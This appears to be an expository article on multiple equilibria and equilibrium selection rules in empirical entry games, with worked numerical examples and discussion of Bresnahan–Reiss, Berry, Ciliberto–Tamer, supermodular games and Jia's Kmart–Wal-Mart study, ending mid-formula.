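# Equilibrium selection rules in empirical entry games and their consequences for policy prediction

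## Why can an entry game have several equilibria, and what is a selection rule?

An entry game is a model in which several firms each decide whether to enter a market, and each firm's profit depends on what the others decide. The market may be an airline route, a small town with room for a pharmacy, or a new technology that firms could adopt. Economists in empirical industrial organisation, which uses data to study firms and markets, estimate these games because they can usually see which firms operate where, but not what it costs them to do so. Firms presumably enter markets where they expect to make money and stay out where they expect a loss, so economists can infer revenues and costs from many such decisions. They can then use the estimated model to compute a counterfactual, which is a prediction of what would happen under a policy or market condition that is not in the data, such as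 a subsidy for entrants.

The same revenues and costs can be consistent with more than one pattern of entry. If a town can support only one pharmacy and two chains are considering it, either chain could be the one that opens, and their costs may not determine which. To get a single prediction, the economist has to add a selection rule, which specifies the pattern that occurs or the probability of each. Otherwise, the economist needs a method that works without one. Borkovsky, Ellickson and colleagues (2014), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria and Information Structures in Empirical Games*, point out that the problem arises both in estimation and when the economist simulates a policy and cannot tell which of several outcomes would follow.

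### The game and its equilibria

In the basic version, all firms decide at the same time whether to enter, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Under complete information, every firm knows its rivals' costs and revenues as well as its own. The economist observes which firms entered, and perhaps the population of the town or the distance between two airports, but doesn't observe part of each firm's cost.

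A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of decisions in which no firm would gain by changing only its own. In an entry game, this means that no firm in the market is losing money and no firm outside would make money by joining. The equilibrium is pure if every firm's decision is certain, and mixed if firms randomise, such as by entering with probability one half.

An example with two firms shows how several equilibria arise. Each firm independently draws an entry cost from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A firm earns revenue of 0.8 if it enters alone and 0.4 if both enter. A firm whose cost is below 0.4 enters whatever its rival does, and a firm whose cost is above 0.8 never enters. A firm whose cost is between 0.4 and 0.8 enters only if its rival stays out.

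A cost falls in the low, middle and high ranges with probability 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and multiplying these gives the probability of each combination:

| | Firm 2's cost below 0.4 | Firm 2's cost 0.4 to 0.8 | Firm 2's cost above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's cost below 0.4 | both enter (0.16) | firm 1 alone (0.16) | firm 1 alone (0.08) |
| Firm 1's cost 0.4 to 0.8 | firm 2 alone (0.16) | either firm alone (0.16) | firm 1 alone (0.08) |
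| Firm 1's cost above 0.8 | firm 2 alone (0.08) | firm 2 alone (0.08) | neither enters (0.04) |

Eight of the nine cells have a single equilibrium, but the middle cell has more than one. Suppose both costs are 0.6. If firm 1 is in the market, firm 2 would lose 0.2 by entering, so it stays out, and firm 1 makes 0.2 and has no reason to leave. The same reasoning applies with the firms swapped, so "firm 1 alone" and "firm 2 alone" are both equilibria. The middle cell, which has probability 0.16, is therefore the region of multiplicity, the set of costs and revenues at which the game has more than one equilibrium.

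There is also a mixed equilibrium in that cell. With costs of 0.6, each firm can enter with probability one half. Its rival then expects revenue of 0.6 from entering, which equals its cost, so it is willing to randomise too. Both firms would enter and lose money a quarter of the time, and neither would serve the market another quarter of the time. Much of the empirical literature sets mixed equilibria aside. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, do so for ease of computation, but note that their method could accommodate them. The rest of the worked example uses only pure equilibria, except where mixing changes the answer.

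### A model that leaves a probability blank

In the example, the model implies that both firms enter with probability 0.16, neither with probability 0.04, and exactly one with probability 0.80, but it does not determine the probability that firm 1 enters alone. Firm 1 is the only possible single entrant in three cells, whose probabilities add up to 0.32. If it also entered alone whenever costs fell in the region of multiplicity, the total would be 0.48. Any probability from 0.32 to 0.48 is compatible with the model, and the same range holds for firm 2.

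Maximum likelihood, the usual way of estimating such a model, needs that number. The likelihood is the probability that the model, at given revenues, assigns to the observed data, and maximum likelihood chooses the revenues that make it largest. Suppose the data cover 1,000 markets: 160 with both firms, 40 with neither, 450 with firm 1 alone and 350 with firm 2 alone. The likelihood multiplies together one probability for every market, but the model doesn't determine that probability for the 800 markets with a single firm. Counting the region of multiplicity in full for both firms does not help, because the four probabilities would then be 0.16, 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48, which sum to 1.16. The excess of 0.16 is exactly the probability of that region. Ciliberto and Tamer describe the same problem in general, a predicted likelihood that sums to more than one.

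Econometricians call a model of this kind incomplete. Chesher and Rosen (2012), in *Simultaneous equations models for discrete outcomes*, call a relation between outcomes and their causes incomplete if, with positive probability, it allows more than one outcome for the same values of the observed and hidden variables. They call it incoherent if, with positive probability, it allows none. Some older papers used "incoherent" for both defects. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, distinguished them for the two-player game.

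Changing the example can easily produce incoherence, where no pure equilibrium exists. Suppose firm 1 is a follower that earns 0.8 next to a rival and only 0.4 alone, firm 2 is unchanged, and both costs are 0.6. If the market is empty, firm 2 enters and firm 1 then joins it. Firm 2 would now rather leave, and once it does, firm 1 would too. The original example has at least one pure equilibrium at every pair of costs, but it doesn't specify which one the firms play when there are two.

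### The selection probability

Supplying that statement repairs the likelihood. Let λ be the probability that firm 1 is the entrant when costs fall in the region of multiplicity. Then

$$\Pr(\text{firm 1 alone}) = 0.32 + 0.16\,\lambda, \qquad \Pr(\text{firm 2 alone}) = 0.32 + 0.16\,(1-\lambda).$$

The four probabilities now sum to one for any λ between 0 and 1. If firm 1 always wins the disputed markets, λ is 1 and the probability that firm 1 enters alone is 0.48. If a fair coin decides who wins them, λ is 0.5 and that probability is 0.40.

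A single λ is a simplification. Firm 1 might win the disputed market more often when its cost is close to 0.4 than when it is close to 0.8, or more often in some regions of the country than in others. Ciliberto and Tamer therefore write the selection probability as a function, which may depend on everything the firms can see. With costs $c_1$ and $c_2$, and with $R_1$ for the costs at which "firm 1 alone" is the only equilibrium and $R_2$ for the region of multiplicity, the formula becomes

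$$\Pr(\text{firm 1 alone}) = \Pr\big((c_1,c_2)\in R_1\big) + \int_{R_2} \lambda(c_1,c_2)\,dF(c_1,c_2),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of costs. The λ in the simpler version is the average of this function over the middle cell. The formal definition in Bontemps and Kumar (2019), in *A Geometric Approach to Inference in Set-Identified Entry Games*, adds the one restriction that any selection rule has to meet: it may put probability only on outcomes that really are equilibria at the costs in question. Nothing else in the theory of the game limits it.

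A complete selection rule has to cover every region of multiplicity, and the number of regions rises with the number of firms. In a game where a firm's profit depends on its rivals only through their number, Bontemps and Kumar's formula gives one region with two firms, eight with three and 43 with four.

The formula also shows why the choice of rule matters. In the 1,000 markets above, firm 1 was alone in 45 percent. With the revenues of the example, this requires λ to be about 0.81, so firm 1 is usually the one that enters in disputed markets. But an economist does not know the revenues in advance. Suppose instead that firm 1 earns about 0.87 alone and firm 2 earns 0.70, that both still earn 0.4 when they share the market, and that a fair coin settles disputed cases. The four probabilities are the same as before, at 0.16, 0.04, 0.45 and 0.35. These data alone therefore cannot show whether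 the firms are equal and the rule favours firm 1, or firm 1 is more profitable and the rule is neutral.

### Counting entrants instead of naming them

The first empirical entry models avoided choosing a selection rule by modeling how many firms enter, not which ones. In the example, the probability of exactly one entrant is 0.80 for any λ, because λ affects only which firm that is. The three possible outcomes (zero, one or two entrants) therefore have definite probabilities, and an economist can write an ordinary likelihood without specifying λ.

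Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss of Stanford University developed the approach. In *Entry in Monopoly Market* (1990), they applied entry models to new-car dealers in isolated American markets and estimated the market size needed to support one dealer and then two. They concluded that a single dealer does not block a second, and that the second dealer's arrival does not lower price-cost margins by much. *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991) covered 202 isolated local markets and five trades, including doctors, dentists, druggists and plumbers. A typical market was a county seat in the western United States, at least 20 miles from the next town of 1,000 people.

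The model is simple here because the firms in a market are alike. Each of $N$ firms earns $v(N)$ before paying a fixed cost $F$, so a market has $N$ firms when $v(N)$ covers $F$ but $v(N+1)$ does not. The probability of $N$ firms is the probability that $F$ lies between those two values. If $F$ is normally distributed, this is an ordered probit, a standard model for ranked outcomes.

The number of firms in towns of different sizes can show how hard those firms compete. In an example from Bresnahan and Reiss, a town needs 2,000 customers to support one firm, while a firm facing full competition needs 4,000 customers to break even. Four firms that appear only once a town has 16,000 customers must therefore be competing hard, whereas four that appear at 8,000 are behaving like a cartel. In the real data, almost all the change in competitive behaviour came with the second and third firms. Prices,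 available for one of the trades, also fell with the second and third entrants and then levelled off. The entry model had not used these prices, so they are good evidence that the firm counts had picked up real changes in competition.

Identical firms are a poor description of airlines, however. One carrier may run a hub at an airport where another has a single gate. Berry (1992), in *Estimation of a Model of Entry in the Airline Industry*, showed that counting still works for a certain kind of difference between firms. The data covered 1,219 routes between the 50 largest American cities in 1980, with as many as 26 potential entrants on a route. In Berry's model the profit of firm $k$ is

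$$\pi_k = v(N) + \phi_k .$$

The first term is common to all firms and falls as the number of entrants $N$ rises. The second is the firm's own advantage or handicap, which does not depend on which other firms enter.

We can prove that $N$ is unique by ranking the firms from highest $\phi$ to lowest and admitting them one by one until the next would lose money. The resulting market of $N^*$ firms is an equilibrium, since every firm inside makes money and every firm outside would not if it entered. If another equilibrium had more firms, say $N$, its weakest firm could be no better than the firm ranked $N$-th. Since the weakest firm makes money, the $N$-th would too in a market of $N$ firms, and admission would not have stopped at $N^*$. If another equilibrium had fewer firms, at least one of the top $N^*$ would be outside. That firm would make money in a market of $N^*$ firms, and therefore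 in a smaller one, so it would enter. Every pure equilibrium therefore has $N^*$ entrants, although the firms ranked $N^*$ and $N^*+1$ may be interchangeable, as the two firms are in the middle cell of the example.

Estimation was still laborious, because a route with 26 potential entrants and 11 actual ones has more than seven million possible sets of entrants to sum over. Berry replaced the sum with simulation. He drew the unobserved parts of profit at random, found the largest number $n$ such that at least $n$ firms would be profitable in a market of $n$, and averaged this number over many draws. He then chose the parameters that brought the averages close to the observed numbers of entrants, without having to determine which of two interchangeable firms entered.

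### When the number is unique, and what it leaves out

With two firms, every pure equilibrium has the same number of entrants if each firm's entry lowers the other's profit, which makes entry decisions strategic substitutes. If entry by one firm raises the other's profit, the decisions are strategic complements and the number of entrants can differ across equilibria. For example, if each firm earns 0.4 when it enters alone and 0.8 when both enter, and entry costs 0.6, the equilibria are "both enter" and "neither enters". de Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, notes that one can still pool these two outcomes into a single event, "both or neither", and estimate from that. Ciliberto and Tamer add that one must know beforehand whether entry helps or hurts the rival, because that determines which outcomes to pool. In some games, nearly every outcome can be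 an equilibrium alongside another, so the pooled event covers almost every outcome and carries almost no information.

With three or more firms that are substitutes, every equilibrium is sure to have the same number of entrants only if a firm's profit depends on how many rivals it faces and not on which ones. For example, suppose one large firm and two small ones each face an entry cost of 0.5. Before that cost, any firm earns 0.8 alone, a small firm earns 0.6 beside the other small firm but 0.3 beside the large one, and the large firm earns 0.4 beside both small ones. Then the large firm entering alone is an equilibrium, and so is entry by the two small firms. Ciliberto and Tamer describe this case, and their estimates for 2,742 airline markets in 2001 suggest that it matters, because American, Delta and United affected rivals' profits differently than Southwest and the low-cost carriers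 did. Berry had acknowledged that his profit function, which ignores rivals' identities, was restrictive, but he defended it as tractable.

According to the lecture notes *Entry and Exit*, the result fails even with two firms if mixed equilibria are allowed. If the firms in the example played the mixed equilibrium whenever there were several equilibria, the probability that both enter would rise from 0.16 to 0.20, the probability that neither enters would rise from 0.04 to 0.08, and the probability that exactly one enters would fall from 0.80 to 0.72.

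Even where the number of entrants is unique, using it alone loses information. In the example, the count depends on the firms' revenues only through the probability that both enter and the probability that neither does. Suppose instead that firm 1 earns 0.9 alone and 0.8 with a rival, while firm 2 earns 0.6 and 0.2. Both enter with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and neither with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, the same as with two equal firms. A researcher who only counts entrants therefore could not tell the two cases apart. Knowing which firms entered would distinguish them without any selection rule, because the strong firm is alone with probability between 0.68 and 0.72, while the range for each of two equal firms is 0.32 to 0.48. In practice, observable differences between markets, such as an airline's presence at each airport, recover some of the lost information. But the count alone is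 not enough to predict whether a particular firm will serve a particular market, which is the subject of many policy questions.

### The families of selection rule

Economists who need the names, or whose game has no unique number of entrants, have mostly completed the model with a rule from one of these families:

- Under a firm-favouring rule the firms always play the equilibrium most profitable for one named firm, and in the two-firm example an order-of-entry rule gives the same result by letting that firm move first.
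- Under a Pareto rule they always play the Pareto-best equilibrium, which every player likes at least as much as every other equilibrium, or always the Pareto-worst, which no player prefers to any other.
- Best-worst randomisation puts each market in the Pareto-best equilibrium with an unknown probability, which the economist estimates, and otherwise in the Pareto-worst one.
- A fixed-probability rule picks among the equilibria by a lottery with the same odds in every market, as Bjorn and Vuong did in 1984 in a model of whether husbands and wives take jobs.
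- A more general estimated rule lets the odds vary with the features of the market or of the equilibrium, for example with whether an equilibrium gives the players the highest joint payoff.

A researcher can also adopt none of these rules and work with inequalities, such as the bounds of 0.32 and 0.48 above, instead of a likelihood.

Some selection rules do not apply to every game. In the worked example, each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it has the market to itself, so neither equilibrium is Pareto-best and the second and third rules cannot select either one.

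## When can equilibria be ranked from Pareto-best to Pareto-worst?

Firms often agree on which equilibrium is better when their entry decisions are complements, but not when they are competing for a market with room for only one. Suppose two restaurants are considering the same street, where a second restaurant would draw enough extra diners to help the first. Each has an entry cost drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example, but revenue is now 0.3 for a firm that enters alone and 0.7 for each firm if both enter. A firm with a cost below 0.3 enters whatever the other does, and a firm with a cost above 0.7 never enters. A firm with a cost between 0.3 and 0.7 enters only if the other does too.

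| | Firm 2's cost below 0.3 | Firm 2's cost 0.3 to 0.7 | Firm 2's cost above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's cost below 0.3 | both enter (0.09) | both enter (0.12) | firm 1 alone (0.09) |
| Firm 1's cost 0.3 to 0.7 | both enter (0.12) | both or neither (0.16) | neither enters (0.12) |
| Firm 1's cost above 0.7 | firm 2 alone (0.09) | neither enters (0.12) | neither enters (0.09) |

The region of multiplicity is again the middle cell, which has probability 0.16. If both costs are 0.6, each firm makes 0.1 when both enter and nothing when neither does, so "both enter" is Pareto-best and "neither enters" is Pareto-worst. This ranking holds throughout the cell because both costs are below 0.7. With costs of 0.6, there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each firm enters with probability 0.75, but each firm's expected profit is zero, the same as from staying out.

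Under the Pareto-best rule, both firms enter with probability 0.33 + 0.16 = 0.49, and the expected number of entrants is 2 × 0.49 + 0.18 = 1.16. Under the Pareto-worst rule, the expected number is 2 × 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.84. The choice between the two pure equilibria changes how many firms enter here, whereas with competing firms it affected only which firm entered.

### The greatest and least equilibria

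With many firms, it is less obvious that one equilibrium is best for all of them. The proof uses lattice theory, which studies ordered sets. A market outcome is a list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, with a 1 for each firm that enters and a 0 for each that stays out. One list is greater than another if it includes every firm in the other and at least one more. Neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) is greater than the other, but (1, 1) is the smallest list that includes both, and (0, 0) is the largest that both include. For any two lists $x$ and $y$, these bounds are written $x \vee y$ and $x \wedge y$. An ordered set is a lattice if every pair has such bounds, and a complete lattice if every nonempty subset does. Every finite lattice is complete, including this one.

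Two theorems do most of the work, and Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, state both. The first is Topkis's monotonicity theorem. Let $f(x, y)$ be a player's payoff from choosing $x$ when the others choose $y$. The theorem has two conditions:

$$f(x,y) + f(x',y) \le f(x \wedge x', y) + f(x \vee x', y),$$

$$f(x,y) - f(x',y) \ \text{ does not fall as } y \text{ rises, whenever } x \ge x'.$$

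Under these conditions, the largest and smallest of the player's best choices do not fall when $y$ rises. The first condition, supermodularity, concerns the player's own decisions. It holds automatically for a firm with a single yes-or-no choice, but for a retail chain choosing among many towns, it requires that a store in one town never make a store in another less worthwhile. The second condition, increasing differences, is strategic complementarity. In an entry game, it means that a firm's gain from entering does not fall when another firm enters. A game is supermodular if every player's payoff meets both conditions. The general definition adds continuity requirements, which any game with a finite number of choices satisfies.

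The second theorem is Tarski's fixed-point theorem, from 1955. Let $V(x)$ be the list of firms that would want to enter if each expected the others to behave as in $x$, with indifferent firms entering. An equilibrium is then a fixed point, a list for which $V(x) = x$. (Ties have probability zero when costs are continuous, so the treatment of indifferent firms does not matter.) By Topkis's theorem, $V$ never falls when $x$ rises. Tarski showed that such a function from a complete lattice to itself always has a fixed point, and that its greatest and least fixed points are

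$$\overline{x} = \sup\{x : V(x) \ge x\}, \qquad \underline{x} = \inf\{x : V(x) \le x\}.$$

In an entry game, $V(x) \ge x$ holds when no firm in the group $x$ loses money. If we merge all such groups, every member still covers its cost, because additional entrants never reduce its profit, and the merged group is the greatest equilibrium. $V(x) \le x$ holds when no firm outside the group wants to join it. The firms that belong to every such group form the least equilibrium.

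A later theorem by Topkis, restated in *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games* (2024), shows that the pure equilibria form a complete lattice of their own, but firms can still disagree about how to rank some of them. Suppose firms 1 and 2 are profitable only together, firms 3 and 4 are profitable only together, and firm 5 is profitable only if the other four all enter. The four equilibria are that nobody enters, 1 and 2 enter, 3 and 4 enter, or all five enter. Every firm likes the last at least as much as the others, and none prefers the first. But firms 1 and 2 disagree with firms 3 and 4 about which of the middle two is better.

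Vives and Vravosinos (2024) note in *Strategic complementarity in games* that if firms are identical and each one's entry strictly helps the others, all pure equilibria are symmetric, so either all firms enter or none does. If only some entered, a firm outside the market would join more entrants than any current entrant has alongside it. It would therefore earn more than they do and would enter.

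### Computing the two extremes

An economist can find the extreme equilibria without checking every possible outcome. The first pass starts with every firm in the market, removes those that would lose money, and repeats this until none of the remaining firms would. A second pass starts with every firm out and adds those that would make money.

For example, suppose each entrant earns 0.1 times the number of entrants, and six firms have these costs:

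| Firm | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

If all six are in, each earns 0.6 and F leaves. The remaining five earn 0.5 each, which is less than E's cost, so E leaves. The remaining four earn 0.4 each, which covers their costs, and E would again earn only 0.5 if it came back. The downward pass therefore ends with A, B, C and D in the market.

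On the upward pass, a firm that enters an empty market earns 0.1, so only A enters. B would then earn 0.2, so it enters too. C or D would earn 0.3 as the third entrant, but neither enters at that level, and the pass ends with A and B in the market. The payoffs to A, B, C and D are 0.32, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.02 in the first equilibrium, while in the second A gets 0.12 and B gets 0.03, so no firm prefers the second.

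The proof that this works is short. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the list with every firm in. No list is greater, so $V(\mathbf{1}) \le \mathbf{1}$. Applying $V$ to both sides preserves the inequality, so $V(V(\mathbf{1})) \le V(\mathbf{1})$, and so on. The lists can only shrink, and at least one firm leaves in every round before the last, so with $N$ firms there are at most $N$ rounds of departures. The pass stops at a list $U$ with $V(U) = U$, which is an equilibrium. To see that $U$ is the greatest one, take any other equilibrium $e$. Since $e \le \mathbf{1}$, applying $V$ to both sides $t$ times gives

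$$e = V^t(e) \le V^t(\mathbf{1}),$$

and the right-hand side eventually equals $U$. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the upward pass ends at the least equilibrium. A market with 26 potential entrants has about 67 million possible outcomes, but each pass has at most 26 rounds in which any firm changes its decision.

Topkis published an algorithm of this kind in 1979. *Quantifying Equilibrium Network Externalities in the ACH Banking Industry* (Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran, 2003) used the two passes to compute the extreme equilibria among banks deciding whether to adopt an electronic payment system. If both passes end at the same list, the equilibrium is unique and no selection rule is needed. This happens for 84 percent of the cost draws in the restaurant example.

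If no firm has yet adopted a new technology and firms respond only to what others did in the previous period, adoption will climb to the least equilibrium and stop there. This is an argument for the Pareto-worst rule in young markets, but it depends on firms being short-sighted. Milgrom and Roberts object that this assumption "attributes extreme foolishness to the players", whose forecasts can be wrong again and again. For a much broader class of learning processes, they prove only that behaviour eventually lies between the least and greatest equilibria.

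### When is more entry better for every firm?

Complementarity ensures that there is a greatest and a least equilibrium, but not that firms prefer the greatest. Milgrom and Roberts give a further condition that is enough for this: a firm that makes the lowest choice, which here is staying out, must not be worse off when others enter. To see why, let $y$ and $z$ be two equilibria with $y \ge z$, and let $\pi_i$ be firm $i$'s profit. Then

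$$\pi_i(y) \ge \pi_i(z_i, y_{-i}),$$

$$\pi_i(z_i, y_{-i}) - \pi_i(0, y_{-i}) \ge \pi_i(z) - \pi_i(0, z_{-i}).$$

The first line holds because $y_i$ is the firm's best response to $y_{-i}$, the other firms' decisions in $y$. The second follows from complementarity. If staying out pays at least as much under $y$ as under $z$, $\pi_i(0, y_{-i}) \ge \pi_i(0, z_{-i})$, the two lines give $\pi_i(y) \ge \pi_i(z)$. Every firm then earns at least as much in the greater equilibrium, so the greatest equilibrium is Pareto-best and the least is Pareto-worst.

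In the basic entry game, a firm that stays out earns zero profit regardless of what its rivals do. The extra condition therefore holds, and complementarity alone is enough to rank the extreme equilibria.

The condition can fail for technology adoption, because a firm that doesn't adopt is still in business and may lose customers to those that do. Suppose two firms each make 0.5 if neither adopts and 0.3 if both do. If only one adopts, it makes 0.4 and the other makes nothing. Adopting reduces a firm's profit by 0.1 if its rival doesn't adopt and raises it by 0.3 if its rival does, so the decisions are complements, and "both adopt" and "neither adopts" are both equilibria. The greatest equilibrium, "both adopt", is Pareto-worst because each firm makes 0.3 instead of 0.5. An economist who wanted the Pareto-best equilibrium and computed the greatest one would therefore select the wrong equilibrium.

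Firms can also disagree about which equilibrium is best. Milgrom and Roberts describe an adoption game in which the old technology served some users well and others badly. The badly served users prefer the equilibrium with the most adoption, which the well-served users like least.

### Competing firms and the sign reversal

In the earlier example, two competing firms each earn 0.8 alone or 0.4 together. At costs of 0.6, the game has no Pareto-best equilibrium, because firm 1 prefers "firm 1 alone", with payoffs (0.2, 0), and firm 2 prefers "firm 2 alone", with payoffs (0, 0.2). The mixed equilibrium has payoffs (0, 0), which are weakly worse than both, so it is the Pareto-worst equilibrium if mixed equilibria count.

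The lattice theorems still apply to this game if we rank entering above staying out for firm 1 but reverse the order for firm 2. Each firm's upward move then makes the other's more attractive, so the reordered decisions are complements and the game is supermodular. Its greatest equilibrium is "firm 1 alone" and its least is "firm 2 alone".

The reversal doesn't change the payoffs, so the firms still disagree about which equilibrium is best. The greatest equilibrium is now best for firm 1 and worst for firm 2, and the least equilibrium is best for firm 2 and worst for firm 1. Milgrom and Roberts find the same conflict in the Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce and each most prefers the equilibrium in which its own output is highest and its rival's is lowest. The reversal therefore doesn't create a Pareto ranking, but it can be used to compute the equilibrium that a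 firm-favouring rule selects. Jia (2008), in *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town*, used it to compute the equilibria most profitable for Kmart and for Wal-Mart.

Whether two firms' decisions are substitutes doesn't always determine whether each firm wants its rival to act. In an oil-exploration game that Milgrom and Roberts analyse, two firms own neighbouring tracts of land, and a firm that drills early shows the other whether there is oil. Early drilling by one firm gives the other a reason to wait, so the decisions are substitutes, but each firm wants its neighbour to drill early. Firm 1 therefore likes best the equilibrium in which firm 2 drills early most often.

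The reversal fails with three competing firms. Whichever firms we relabel, at least two will have their choices in the same order, and a higher choice by one of those two still makes a higher choice less attractive to the other. Suppose three firms each have a cost of 0.6 and earn 0.8 alone but at most 0.4 with any rival. There are three pure equilibria, each with one entrant. If we reverse the order for firms 2 and 3, "firm 1 alone" is the greatest equilibrium, but neither "firm 2 alone" nor "firm 3 alone" ranks above the other, so there is no least pure equilibrium. An upward pass would start with firm 1 out and firms 2 and 3 in. Firms 2 and 3 would leave, all three would then enter the empty market, and all three would leave again, so the pass would never end.

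With more than two firms, the device works if the firms form two camps and a firm's entry never harms others in its own camp and never helps those in the other. Two airline alliances might meet this condition, but three independent carriers on a route would not.

Vives and Vravosinos point out that the order is partly the researcher's choice. A researcher who could choose it after finding the equilibria could present most games as games of complements, but the label would then have very little predictive value. The order is useful only if the researcher can justify it from the structure of profits before solving the game.

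### How the extremes move when conditions change

Suppose that raising a parameter $t$, such as market size, makes entry more attractive to every firm, whatever the others decide. Milgrom and Roberts prove that the greatest and least equilibria of a supermodular game then cannot fall as $t$ rises. Because $V$ rises with $t$, more groups of firms can sustain themselves, so merging them all produces a group at least as large as before.

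A change in demand can move the greatest and least equilibria by very different amounts. In the six-firm example, suppose demand grows and each entrant earns an extra 0.06. On the downward pass, F still leaves, but E now earns 0.56 and stays, so the greatest equilibrium grows from four firms to five. On the upward pass, A and B enter as before, then C earns 0.36 as the third entrant, D earns 0.46 as the fourth, and E earns 0.56 as the fifth, so the least equilibrium grows from two firms to the same five. The growth in demand therefore adds one firm under the Pareto-best rule and three under the Pareto-worst rule.

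The theorem covers only the greatest and least equilibria. If demand grew by just 0.02 per entrant, neither would change, but a market that moved from the greatest to the least would lose two firms even though conditions had improved. Entry can also fall within other equilibria when conditions improve. In the mixed equilibrium of the restaurant example, lowering both firms' costs from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces each firm's probability of entry from 0.75 to 0.5, because that probability must keep the other firm indifferent between entering and staying out.

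There is good reason to distrust that prediction, because the mixed equilibrium is unstable. If one restaurant became slightly more likely to enter than the equilibrium requires, the other would want to enter for certain, and play would move further from the equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos cite general results showing that equilibria are unstable under a broad class of learning processes if at least two players randomise, or if the equilibrium falls continuously as the parameter rises. Excluding mixed equilibria is therefore easier to defend for complementary firms than for competing ones.

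For two competing firms, the theorem applies only after the sign reversal, which restricts its use. If firm 1's revenue rises, then in both extreme equilibria firm 1 is at least as likely to enter as before and firm 2 is no more likely to. But a growing town makes entry more attractive to both firms. In the relabelled game, this favours a higher action for one firm and a lower action for the other, so the theorem gives no prediction.

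A weaker result still holds in the setting of *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2023), where entry becomes more attractive to a firm when conditions improve and less attractive when its rival enters. Whatever the selection rule, the probability that both firms enter cannot fall as conditions improve, provided that the distribution of their profit functions does not change with conditions. If both firms enter under poor conditions, each is willing to do so despite the other's presence. Under better conditions, each will enter whatever its rival does, so "both enter" is the only equilibrium.

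### What the extremes bracket

In a supermodular game, every pure equilibrium lies between the least and the greatest. Milgrom and Roberts show that these two also bound all mixed equilibria and every choice that survives the repeated elimination of strictly dominated choices, meaning choices that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The two passes carry out this elimination. In the original six-firm example, F stays out because it loses money even if everyone enters, and E, knowing this, stays out too. A enters even if nobody else does, and B follows, which leaves only C and D undecided. In the mixed equilibrium, C enters with probability 0.8 and D with probability 0.5, while the other firms do what they do in both the least and the greatest equilibrium. Echenique (2000), in *Mixed Equilibria in Games of Strategic Complementarities*, proves that when each player makes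 a single decision, such as whether to enter, the greatest and least equilibria are always pure, even if mixed ones are allowed.

Any quantity that rises with entry therefore lies between its values at the two extreme equilibria. In the restaurant example, the expected number of entrants is between 0.84 and 1.16 under any selection rule. Each firm's profit also lies between its values at these equilibria, as long as other firms' entry does not hurt a firm that stays out.

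Quantities that do not rise steadily with entry can fall outside the range between their values under the Pareto-best and Pareto-worst rules. The probability of exactly one restaurant is 0.18 under both rules, but it would be 0.26 if the firms always played the mixed equilibrium when there are multiple equilibria. An economist who computed only the Pareto-best and Pareto-worst cases would wrongly conclude that this probability does not depend on the selection rule.

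In the relabelled game between two competitors, the two extreme equilibria bound each firm's own entry. They do not bound the total number of entrants, which is one in both extreme equilibria but can be zero or two in the mixed equilibrium.

The bounds may also be too wide to be useful. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that the highest and lowest possible outcomes can both be equilibria, in which case the bounds exclude nothing. For identical complementary firms, this happens whenever there is more than one pure equilibrium.

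### Best for the firms, but not necessarily for anyone else

The Pareto-best equilibrium is best only among equilibria, so the firms may do better at an outcome that is not an equilibrium. In the original six-firm example, the four entrants in the greatest equilibrium make a combined profit of 0.62. If E also entered, it would lose 0.05, but each of the other four would gain 0.1, and the combined profit would be 0.97. If all six entered, it would be 1.37. E and F stay out because they do not count the benefit to the other firms. A policy that brought them in could therefore raise total profit even in a market already at its Pareto-best equilibrium.

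The ranking also leaves out anyone who is not a player. When firms compete on price, an increase by one often gives the others a reason to raise theirs, which can make the pricing game supermodular. If such a game has several equilibria, Milgrom and Roberts note that all the firms prefer the one with the highest prices, but customers who buy the same goods would prefer the one with the lowest. This conflict does not arise under several common models of demand, including the linear and logit models, because Milgrom and Roberts show that the equilibrium is then unique. The Pareto ranking does count consumers when they are players, as in an adoption game where they choose how to make payments.

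More entry is not always better for society either. Vives and Vravosinos discuss a finding by Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston that markets tend to attract too many firms when each entrant takes business from the others. Suppose the two competing firms have costs of 0.3 instead of 0.6. Both enter, and each makes a profit of 0.1. Their combined revenue is 0.8, the same as one firm would earn alone, so the second entrant spends 0.3 without adding to that revenue. Its entry benefits society only if consumers gain more than 0.3 from lower prices or greater choice, and data on which firms entered do not show how much consumers gained.

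## What follows from choosing the equilibrium most profitable for one firm?

Competing firms prefer different equilibria, so under this rule the researcher must pick one firm and select the equilibrium most profitable for it. Jia applied the rule to the discount chains Kmart and Wal-Mart. She estimated the model under three selection rules, so her results show how much the choice of rule mattered in that one industry.

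### Two chains in 2,065 counties

The data cover the 2,065 US counties, out of 3,140, with average populations between 5,000 and 64,000. Between 1988 and 1997, the share of these counties with a Kmart fell from 21 to 19 percent, while the share with a Wal-Mart rose from 32 to 48 percent. The average number of small discount stores per county, those with fewer than 20 employees, fell from 4.75 in 1978 to 3.79 in 1988 and 3.46 in 1997. Jia wanted to know how much of this decline the chains caused, and how much a chain gains from placing its stores near one another.

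The model has three stages. Small stores first enter without expecting the chains. Kmart and Wal-Mart then choose all their locations at the same time, and small stores finally leave or enter in response. If chain $i$ opens a store in county $m$, the store's profit is

$$X_m\beta_i + \delta_{ij}D_{jm} + \delta_{is}\ln(N_m+1) + \delta_{ii}\sum_{l\neq m}\frac{D_{il}}{Z_{ml}} + \text{shocks}.$$

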